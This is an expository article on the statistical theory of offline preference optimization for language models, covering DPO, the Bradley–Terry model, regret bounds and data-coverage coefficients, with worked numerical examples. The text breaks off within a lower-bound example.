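# Statistical theory of offline preference optimization and data coverage

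## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Offline preference optimization trains a language model on a dataset of comparisons that stays fixed during training. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or another AI model. The aim is to train the model to favour the preferred kind of response over the rejected kind, including on prompts outside the dataset.

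The approach grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which normally has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to the comparisons. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, sampling new responses from the language model throughout. This second stage takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to skip it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which fits the language model directly to the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss and no sampling during training.

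In offline preference optimization, the comparisons are between responses that some earlier model wrote, but the trained model will write different ones. Whether the training works depends on how far evidence about the old responses supports conclusions about the new ones, which the loss does not measure. Learning theorists study this question and how many comparisons are needed.

### Prompts, responses and policies

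Most theorems treat the problem as a contextual bandit, in which a learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward. The situation is a prompt $x$ drawn from some distribution $\rho$, and the action is the entire response $y$. A language model is a policy $\pi$, which gives each response a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$.

Real models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so $\pi(y\mid x)$ is a product of many token probabilities. Treating the whole response as one action is still a reasonable simplification. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that each new state is just the text so far, with no outside randomness. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) say in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that their main theorem holds unchanged for a policy that picks tokens in sequence. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens,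 there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of length 100, each a separate action. Any dataset can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so the learner has to generalize from some responses to others.

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. The sampling distribution $\mu$ is the distribution that the compared responses come from. Each of $n$ prompts gets two independent responses from $\mu$, and the annotator labels one the winner. Rafailov and colleagues draw the pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and many theorems assume this. In practice, developers like to reuse public datasets that another model generated, so $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can differ. For such datasets, Rafailov and colleagues first train a stand-in reference policy on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch but may not remove it.

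### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from labels one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ and the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

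Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators are equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal rewards. They prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Only an infinite difference would make the preference certain, and the theorems assume that rewards lie within a fixed range, so there is always some chance that annotators prefer the worse response. The model also rules out cycles, in which annotators mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

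In this formula, the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 produce a 73% preference, and so do rewards of 102 and 101, so the two cases cannot be distinguished with any number of labels. The unknown shift may also vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy under the objective described below. The missing information is therefore harmless when choosing among responses to a given prompt, but it would matter when deciding whether either of two answers is good enough to show to a user.

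### From a reward to a policy

Maximizing reward alone is a poor goal. The maximizer typically puts all its probability on a single response per prompt, and Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a "safety reward" whose maximizer declines to answer anything. A learned reward also has errors that a greedy policy will find. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

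$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses from $\pi$, of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

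This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging the objective for a single prompt turns it into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$. The first term does not involve $\pi$ and the second is never positive, so the best policy is $\pi^*_\beta$ itself. Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally likely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a reward gap of 1. At $\beta=1$ the optimal policy gives the better one 73% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds in its favour are $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1.

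Two-stage RLHF approximates this solution by fitting $r^*$ and then running reinforcement learning. DPO reads the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r^*(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response and nobody can compute it. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from any difference in reward, and differences are all that Bradley–Terry uses. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy's log-ratio in place of the reward and fit it by maximum likelihood. Writing $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

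$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

The quantity $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ is the policy's implicit reward. DPO is therefore still reward modelling, with the language model as the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form loses no generality under mild conditions, because every class of equivalent rewards contains one that can be written this way for some policy.

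When $\beta$ is small, fitting even modest preferences in the data requires large changes in probability. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and a policy has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. Its implicit reward gap is $0.1\times\log 4\approx0.14$, which predicts a preference of only 53%. To predict 73%, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of about 22,000.

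Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), a method related to DPO, in 2023. It maximizes the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed policy, minus a KL penalty of weight $\tau$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes IPO's offline loss as a squared error that pulls the log-ratio gap of each labelled pair towards $1/(2\tau)$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for IPO's optimal policy in which the sampling distribution $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ have separate roles, whereas DPO's target under Bradley–Terry depends only on the reward, $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

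### What a guarantee states

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a policy, without any penalty. A typical theorem compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with a comparator policy $\pi^*$ and has this form: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the $n$ comparisons,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon.$$

The difference on the left is the regret. The allowance $\delta$ covers the chance that a random dataset is misleading. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, at most one dataset in twenty leads to a policy more than 0.1 units of reward below the comparator. A theorem of this kind specifies how $\varepsilon$ depends on $n$, on the set of policies the learner searches, and on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses of particular policies. The comparator is often the optimal policy, but it need not be. Huang and colleagues state their main bound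 for every comparator at once, so a reader can pick the best policy for which the bound is still small.

The set of candidate policies, $\Pi$, contains every policy that a given network architecture can represent. Nearly every guarantee assumes realizability, which means that $\Pi$ contains the algorithm's target policy. For DPO, the target is $\pi^*_\beta$, and by the log-ratio formula, realizability is equivalent to the implied class of reward functions containing the true reward, up to a shift per prompt. Nobody can check realizability for a real model. If $\Pi$ contains only an approximation to the target, more comparisons of the same kind may not remove all the error.

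The theorems also need a measure of how large $\Pi$ is. For simplicity, most count its members, and the error bound grows with $\log|\Pi|$. For a real network with seven billion 16-bit weights, $\log|\Pi|\approx 8\times10^{10}$, which is far more than the number of comparisons in any preference dataset, so the bound is too large to be informative. Huang and colleagues remark that standard arguments extend their result to infinite classes by replacing the count with finer measures of complexity. Even so, the theorems are better guides to how error scales with coverage and sample size than to the number of labels a particular model needs.

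Papers also differ in which regret they bound. Huang and colleagues use plain reward, as above. Song and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues use the KL-regularized objective, $J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)$. The two can disagree about which of two policies is better. Return to the prompt with two equally likely responses, give them rewards 1 and 0, and set $\beta=1$:

| Policy | Expected reward | Regularized value |
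|---|---|---|
| Better response 73% of the time | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Better response always | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The first policy has no regret in the regularized objective but a regret of 0.27 in plain reward, while the second has no regret in plain reward but some in the regularized objective. A bound on regularized regret still gives a bound on plain regret, which is at most the regularized regret plus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This added term is small when $\beta$ is small or the comparator $\pi^*$ stays near the reference policy.

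With rewards between 0 and $R$, plain regret cannot exceed $R$, but regularized regret is unbounded because the KL divergence is infinite whenever $\hat\pi$ gives any probability to a response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never produces. A theorem showing unbounded regularized regret may therefore describe a policy that loses little actual reward.

### What maximum likelihood delivers

Given these assumptions, the comparisons do support one firm conclusion. Write $\Delta_{\hat r}=\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)$ for the fitted reward difference on a pair and $\Delta_{r^*}$ for the true one. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

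$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\Delta_{\hat r}-\Delta_{r^*}\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;C\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This is the in-distribution error bound. Song and colleagues use a version for explicit reward models, and Huang and colleagues prove one for implicit rewards, with reward differences clipped to the range that the true reward allows. The constant $C$ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

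The first of the proof's two steps bounds the error in the predicted preference probabilities. For a wrong candidate, let $h^2$ be the squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions) between its predicted preferences and the true ones, averaged over pairs from $\mu$. The chance that this candidate fits $n$ labels at least as well as the truth does is at most $(1-h^2/2)^n\le e^{-nh^2/2}$. Summing over all candidates, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no candidate with $h^2$ above $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ is selected. This step requires realizability, because the selected candidate is guaranteed to fit at least as well as the truth only if the truth is among the candidates.

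The constant comes from the second step, which converts probabilities into rewards. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the threshold for $h^2$ is about 0.002. For a pair that annotators split evenly, an $h^2$ of that size corresponds to an error of about 4.5 percentage points in the preference probability, or 0.18 in the reward gap. For a pair with a 95% preference, the logistic curve is flatter, and the same $h^2$ corresponds to an error of about 0.4 in the reward gap.

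The bound applies to an average over pairs like those in the data, so it does not guarantee that the fitted reward is right for each response. Song and colleagues argue that the common claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF depends on the reward being accurate at every prompt and response, and that supervised learning cannot in general provide this accuracy.

A fit can have a small average error on pairs from $\mu$ but a much larger one on pairs that include a response from the trained policy. Suppose $\mu$ produces a certain response once in 1,000 draws, and the fit overrates that response by 2 units of reward and gets every other response right. About one pair in 500 contains it, so the mean squared error over pairs from $\mu$ is 0.008. If the trained policy gives that response half the time, the same fit has a mean squared error of 2 on pairs that match one response from the policy with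 one from $\mu$, which is 250 times larger.

Regret depends on errors of the second kind. Both DPO and an exact version of two-stage RLHF return a policy that is optimal for the fitted reward $\hat r$ under the KL penalty. From that fact Xiong and colleagues derive a decomposition which implies

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[r^*-\hat r\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat r-r^*\big].$$

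The first term is how much $\hat r$ underrates the comparator's responses on average, and the second is how much it overrates the learned policy's. Neither average is over $\mu$. The second term is harder to control because $\hat\pi$ depends on the same data as $\hat r$ and tends to favor responses that $\hat r$ scores too highly. Any offline method therefore depends on whether accuracy on the responses in the dataset carries over to the responses the trained policy will produce.

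## Coverage: how well the data represent a policy

Accuracy on the dataset carries over to a trained policy only if the dataset contains enough of the responses the policy gives. Learning theorists measure this with coverage coefficients, also called concentrability coefficients. Most of these start from the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$. A ratio of 20 means the policy gives a response 20 times as often as the sampling distribution does. The problem predates language models, and in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) name limited coverage and the mismatch between data and target policy as fundamental challenges whenever a learner has only a fixed dataset.

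### The largest ratio and the average ratio

The two basic coefficients take the maximum of this ratio and its average under the policy:

$$C^\pi_\infty=\max_{x,y:\,\rho(x)>0}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The first is $L_\infty$ coverage and the second is $L_1$ coverage. Both equal 1 when $\pi=\mu$ and are larger otherwise. $L_1$ coverage never exceeds $L_\infty$ coverage, because an average never exceeds a maximum. Both are infinite if the policy ever gives a response that $\mu$ never produces.

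Consider one prompt with three possible responses, where the data come from the reference policy and $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}=(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.01)$.

| Policy | $L_1$ coverage | $L_\infty$ coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The reference policy, (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly more of the third, (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.2 | 5 |
| Even split between the first two, (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Always the second, (0, 1, 0) | 11.1 | 11.1 |
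| Always the third, (0, 0, 1) | 100 | 100 |

For the even split, the ratios are $0.5/0.90\approx0.56$ and $0.5/0.09\approx5.56$, and their average is about 3.1. The policy in the second row has almost the same $L_\infty$ coverage, because it gives the third response five times as often as that response appears in the data. But it gives that response only 5% of the time, so its average ratio is close to 1.

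$L_1$ coverage also averages over prompts. If a policy has a ratio of 1,000 on 1% of prompts and matches the data on the rest, its $L_1$ coverage is about 11 and its $L_\infty$ coverage is 1,000. When bounds in terms of both are available, the $L_1$ bound is therefore stronger.

$L_1$ coverage also measures how far $\pi$ is from $\mu$. Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as $D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\frac12\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\pi/\mu-1)^2\big]$, and expanding the square gives $C^\pi=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$. Many textbooks omit the ½, which makes $C^\pi$ one plus the divergence.

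### From error on the data to error under the policy

Coverage matters because it limits how much an error can grow when the responses come from $\pi$ instead of $\mu$. Let $f(x,y)$ be any error, such as the gap between a fitted reward and the true one. Rewriting an average over $\pi$ as a weighted average over $\mu$, and then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[|f|\big]=\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,|f|\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)^2\right]}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f^2\big]}=\sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f^2\big]}.$$

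The last step holds because averaging $(\pi/\mu)^2$ over $\mu$ is the same as averaging $\pi/\mu$ over $\pi$. The resulting bound is the change-of-measure inequality. $L_\infty$ coverage gives a similar bound on the squared error, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^2]\le C^\pi_\infty\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f^2]$.

Suppose the mean squared error on the data is 0.01 in the three-response example. Then the average error is at most 0.17 under the even split, 0.33 for always giving the second response, and 1 for always giving the third. These limits are attainable. For example, if the error is 1 on the third response and 0 on the others, the mean squared error on the data is exactly 0.01, and a policy that always gives the third response has an average error of 1. A tighter bound therefore requires knowing something about which errors can occur, in addition to the mean squared error and the ratios.

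Preference data complicate this because the in-distribution error bound applies to pairs of responses from $\mu$. Let $\epsilon_\mu$ be the mean squared error of the fitted reward differences on such pairs. Song and colleagues change the distribution of both responses at once, one to the comparator and the other to the learned policy. Each change introduces a factor of $C$, a bound on $L_\infty$ coverage, inside the square root, so their regret bound is proportional to $C\sqrt{\epsilon_\mu}$.

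Switching one response at a time is cheaper. Let $g=\hat r-r^*$ be the error of the fitted reward. The regret decomposition derived from Xiong and colleagues' result has $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]$ on its right-hand side. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]$ from both terms changes nothing, but each term is now an average over pairs in which one response still comes from $\mu$. The change-of-measure inequality then gives

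$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\Big(\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}+\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\Big)\sqrt{\epsilon_\mu}.$$

If both policies have coverage 100, the multiplier is 20, against 100 in the first argument.

These are worst-case bounds, so the estimated value of a poorly covered policy may still be accurate. Suppose a fit overrates the third response by 1 and gets the others right, so that $\epsilon_\mu\approx0.02$. For the policy that always gives the second response, the bound allows an error of 0.47 in its value relative to $\mu$, but the actual error is 0.01. However, a learner with only this dataset cannot tell this fit from one whose errors fall on the second response.

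### Which policies the data must cover

The last bound contains the coverage of two policies. The comparator $\pi^*$ is fixed in advance, whereas $\hat\pi$ could be any policy in the class $\Pi$. Without some way of limiting which policy comes out, one has to allow for the worst:

$$\text{single-policy coverage: } C^{\pi^*},\qquad\text{all-policy coverage: } \max_{\pi\in\Pi}C^\pi.$$

Both also have $L_\infty$ versions. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) give this reason for the all-policy coefficient in their bound, where the learner fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it.

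In the three-response example, single-policy coverage is 3.1 if the comparator is the even split and 11.1 if it always gives the second response. All-policy coverage is 100 if $\Pi$ contains the policy that always gives the third. Excluding every policy that gives the third response more than 5% of the time would lower it to 11.1. If $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, all-policy coverage is one divided by the smallest probability that $\mu$ gives to any response, which is at least the number of possible responses, or about $10^{470}$ for 100-token responses. A real network cannot represent every policy, but nobody knows how much this lowers all-policy coverage.

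Song and colleagues trace all-policy coverage to Munos and Szepesvári's 2008 analysis of fitted value iteration, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Single-policy guarantees spread with several papers on cautious learning in 2020 and 2021, including one by Rashidinejad and colleagues. Huang and colleagues call single-policy coverage the gold standard for offline learning. Under such a guarantee, the learned policy performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. When $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference policy is one of these, with coverage 1, so training cannot make the model much worse. For preferences without an underlying reward function, theorists also use unilateral coverage, which is more demanding than single-policy coverage.

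There is also a condition between these two extremes. For $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, Song and colleagues define local coverage as the largest ratio over all policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy:

$$C_{\varepsilon}=\max\left\{\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;:\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon,\;\rho(x)>0\right\}.$$

They use it in their guarantee for two-stage RLHF. In the three-response example, it is about 8 for a KL limit of 0.1 and about 36 for a limit of 1, and it reaches the all-policy value of 100 at a limit of 4.6. The limit excludes policies that depart completely from the reference, but Song and colleagues point out that the remaining ratios can still be exponentially large. For example, a policy with a KL divergence below 1 can give 10% of its output to a response that the reference policy produces once in 220,000 draws,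 a ratio of about 22,000.

### Long responses

For a language model, the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for each token. A ratio of 1.1 at every token corresponds to a small change in style, but over 100 tokens the product is $1.1^{100}\approx13{,}800$. At 1.01 per token, the product is 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. To keep the product below 10 over 1,000 tokens, the geometric mean of the token ratios must stay below about 1.0023.

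The ratio still compounds across tokens when it is averaged. If the average next-token ratio under the policy is $c$ after every prefix, the $L_1$ coverage for $H$ tokens is $c^H$. A policy that differs slightly from the data at every token can have worse coverage than one that makes a few large changes. For example, doubling the probability of the chosen token at five points and leaving the other probabilities unchanged gives a ratio of 32 at any length.

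This problem is partly limited for the policy that DPO targets. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the ratio of $\pi^*_\beta$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never exceeds $e^{R/\beta}$, because the normalizing sum $Z(x)$ is at least 1. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this limit is about 22,000, regardless of the response's length. Other policies in $\Pi$ can exceed this limit. In their DPO theorem, Jia and colleagues assume that the log-ratio of every policy in the class lies within a similar range.

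### Coverage through shared features

On these figures almost no long-response dataset covers anything, yet offline training often improves real models. One possible explanation is that probability ratios are too pessimistic, because they allow the error on each response to be unrelated to the error on every other. A model that generalizes cannot make arbitrary errors. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, note that one can relax density-ratio coverage by testing it only against functions in the relevant class. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of errors that the learner could make, a coefficient of this type is

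$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^2]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[f^2]}.$$

It never exceeds $L_\infty$ coverage, and it can be far smaller when $\mathcal{F}$ is small.

The best-understood case is linear, where the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features $\phi(x,y)$ plus a shift for each prompt. Since only differences in reward matter, coverage depends on how much the features vary. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) define $V(\pi)$ as the covariance matrix of the features under $\pi$, averaged over prompts. Their coverage coefficient is the smallest $C$ for which $V(\pi)\preceq C\,V(\mu)$, so the variance of the features in any direction is at most $C$ times as large under the policy $\pi$ as under the data distribution $\mu$.

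Suppose the three responses have a single feature with values 0, ½ and 1. The feature's variance is about 0.029 under $\mu=(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.01)$ and 0.0625 under an even split between the second and third responses. The split's feature coverage is the ratio of the two variances, about 2.1, while its $L_1$ coverage is 28 and its $L_\infty$ coverage is 50. The data contain few examples of the third response, but few are enough because every comparison between the first two also helps to estimate the one unknown weight.

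This coefficient does not detect poor coverage of a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt. Such a policy has zero covariance, so its coefficient is zero however rare the response is in the data. Bounding the error in the value of such a policy also requires comparing its average features with those of the data. Kim and colleagues apply the coefficient to softmax policies, which spread their probability across responses.

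Features can even cover a response that the data never contain. In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the dataset contains only the first two. Every probability ratio for the third response is infinite. But the second response lies exactly halfway between the others, so the reward difference between the third and the second equals the difference between the second and the first. Enough comparisons of the first two responses therefore determine the third. Song and colleagues measure coverage here by

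$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\phi(y)^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi(y)\big],\qquad\Sigma_\mu=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top\big].$$

When $\pi=\mu$, the coefficient equals the number of features, which is 2 here. If the data are split evenly between the first two responses, a policy that always gives the third has a coefficient of 10. In general, the coefficient depends on the number of features and how far the policy's features extend beyond those in the data, not on the number of possible responses.

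Song and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. The 10,000 comparisons covered only the first 50 responses, and the best response was not among them. Both DPO and a two-stage method raised the probability of the best response and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data. In a second simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, the data covered half of the responses. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the comparisons contained no information about the rewards of those responses.

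The benefit depends on responses sharing features. Kim and colleagues show that when each response has a feature of its own, the largest coefficient grows roughly as $e^R$, where $R$ is the maximum distance between the sampling policy's parameters and the target's. The reward must also be linear in the features. If the true rewards in Song and colleagues' example were 0, 1 and −2, a linear fit to the first two would predict 2 for the third, and more comparisons of the same kind would make the learner more confident in that wrong prediction. For a real language model, nobody has a fixed list of features in which the reward is known to be linear, and training changes the model's internal features. Huang and colleagues note that the linear results do not apply directly to large language models. Feature coverage is a plausible reason why offline training can work despite enormous probability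 ratios, but nobody can yet use it to certify a particular dataset.

### Coverage of steps and of whole trajectories

Recent work on offline reinforcement learning offers another way around the compounding of ratios. It treats a task as a sequence of $H$ steps, in each of which the learner sees a state $s_h$ and takes an action $a_h$. A complete sequence is a trajectory $\tau$. Jia and colleagues compare two coefficients,

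$$C_{\text{traj}}=\max_\tau\frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^\mu(\tau)},\qquad C_{\text{sa}}=\max_{h,\,s_h,\,a_h}\frac{d^\pi(s_h,a_h)}{d^\mu(s_h,a_h)},$$

where $d^\pi$ is the probability that $\pi$ produces the trajectory, or reaches the state and takes the action there.

The per-step coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ is never larger than the trajectory coefficient, since many trajectories pass through the same state. Suppose the state records only the step number, each action in the data was chosen from two options by coin flip, and the policy always takes the first. Per-step coverage is then 2, while trajectory coverage is $2^H$, or about $10^{30}$ for $H = 100$ steps.

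Feedback on each step allows a learner to manage with the smaller coefficient. With feedback only on whole trajectories, as in preference data, this is less obvious, because a fitted reward could be badly wrong at two steps with errors that cancel in the total. Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller coefficient is still enough if the reward is a sum over steps. For an error $f(\tau)$ that adds up bounded per-step errors, they show that, up to a constant,

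$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[|f(\tau)|\big]\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{H^3\,C_{\text{sa}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]}.$$

Their argument relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state does not depend on how the learner reached it. In the data, any route into a common state can therefore combine with any route out. If the error accumulated on the way in varied a lot between routes, some combinations would have a large total error. Since the total error is small on the data, the errors before and after each common state must be nearly constant across routes. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the policy visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the data do. The bound therefore depends on the mismatch at single steps rather than on a product of ratios across steps. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues,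 2025) simplifies the proof and improves the dependence on $H$.

Ren and Xie also give a cautious algorithm that needs only per-step coverage of the comparator, and they extend its guarantee to comparisons of trajectories. Per-step coverage may not be enough when the outcome is not a sum over steps. Ren and Xie show that if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, any offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even when per-step coverage is constant. For some other nonlinear outcomes, they prove that the number needed grows only polynomially with $H$ under structural conditions, chiefly that the outcome preserves enough information about the rewards at single steps.

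None of this reduces the coverage requirement for an ordinary language model. Its state is the entire text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state. The last state and action together contain the whole response, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that per-step coverage then essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. They expect the gain in settings such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

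### When the data come from another model

The examples so far have used data from the reference policy, so a policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is also close to the data, although how well the data cover it depends on the measure of closeness. When the comparisons come from another model, a policy can be very close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but far from the data. For example, the reference policy could still be $(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.01)$ while the responses come from a different model with $\mu=(0.10,\,0.10,\,0.80)$.

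| Policy | KL from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $L_1$ coverage by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $L_1$ coverage by $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference policy | 0 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Always the second response | 2.4 | 11.1 | 10 |
| Always the third response | 4.6 | 100 | 1.25 |

The policy furthest from the reference is now the best covered of the three, so a penalty for leaving $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ pushes the learner away from the response that the data cover best. A single-policy guarantee also protects the starting model less here, because that model has coverage 8.2. If $\mu$ never produced the first response, that coverage would be infinite.

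The guarantees still make sense if one computes coverage against the right distribution. Kim and colleagues make this substitution explicit for their lower bound on offline learning: if a different language model wrote the responses, its coverage replaces that of the base policy. Closeness to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ helps only as far as the data cover $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, since

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu}=\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\mu}.$$

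This gives some support to Rafailov and colleagues' recommendation for such datasets, which is to train a stand-in reference policy on the preferred responses. When two responses come independently from $\mu$, the probability that a given response is the winner is at most twice its probability under $\mu$, because it has only two chances to appear in the pair. A stand-in that matched the distribution of winners exactly would therefore have a probability ratio to $\mu$ of at most 2. A real stand-in learns from finitely many examples and also gives some probability to responses that $\mu$ rarely or never produces, and for those responses the bound of 2 no longer holds.

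Mixing sources can help too. If equal shares of the data come from $k$ models, a policy's coverage by the mixture is at most $k$ times its coverage by the single model that covers it best. But calculating coverage requires the probability of each response under $\mu$, which people who reuse a public dataset may not have.

Even when the probabilities are known, sampling from the policy and averaging the ratios can give a badly wrong estimate of the $L_1$ coverage. Suppose a policy gives a certain response 1% of the time, while $\mu$ gives it once in a billion draws. That response alone adds 100,000 to the $L_1$ coverage, and a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing it.

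## What a fixed dataset cannot reveal

The coverage bounds are upper limits on error, so a large coefficient does not prove that offline training will fail. Proving a lower bound requires comparing two possible worlds that produce the same data but call for different policies. Because a learner cannot tell from the data which world it is in, it cannot do well in both.

### Two worlds with the same comparisons

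The argument starts from the probability of the dataset. Up to a constant, a reward function $r$ gives $n$ labelled pairs the probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^n \rho(x_i)\,\mu(y_i^+\mid x_i)\,\mu(y_i^-\mid x_i)\;\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Only the last factor in the dataset's probability depends on the reward, and only at responses that appear in the data. Two reward functions that agree on every compared response therefore give the dataset the same probability, however much they disagree elsewhere. A learner is any procedure, possibly randomized, that turns a dataset into a policy. Given the same dataset, it produces each policy with the same probability whichever reward function is true.

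Suppose there is a single prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives one rare response with probability 0.0001. That response has reward 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad world, while every other response has the baseline reward of 0.5 in both. Developers draw 2,000 pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. All 4,000 draws miss the rare response with probability $0.9999^{4000}\approx0.67$. This probability is the same in both worlds because rewards do not affect the sampling.

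For datasets that miss the rare response, let $q$ be the average probability that the learned policy gives it.

| | Good world | Bad world |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best response | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of the learned policy | $0.5+0.5q$ | $0.5-0.5q$ |
| Regret | $0.5(1-q)$ | $0.5q$ |

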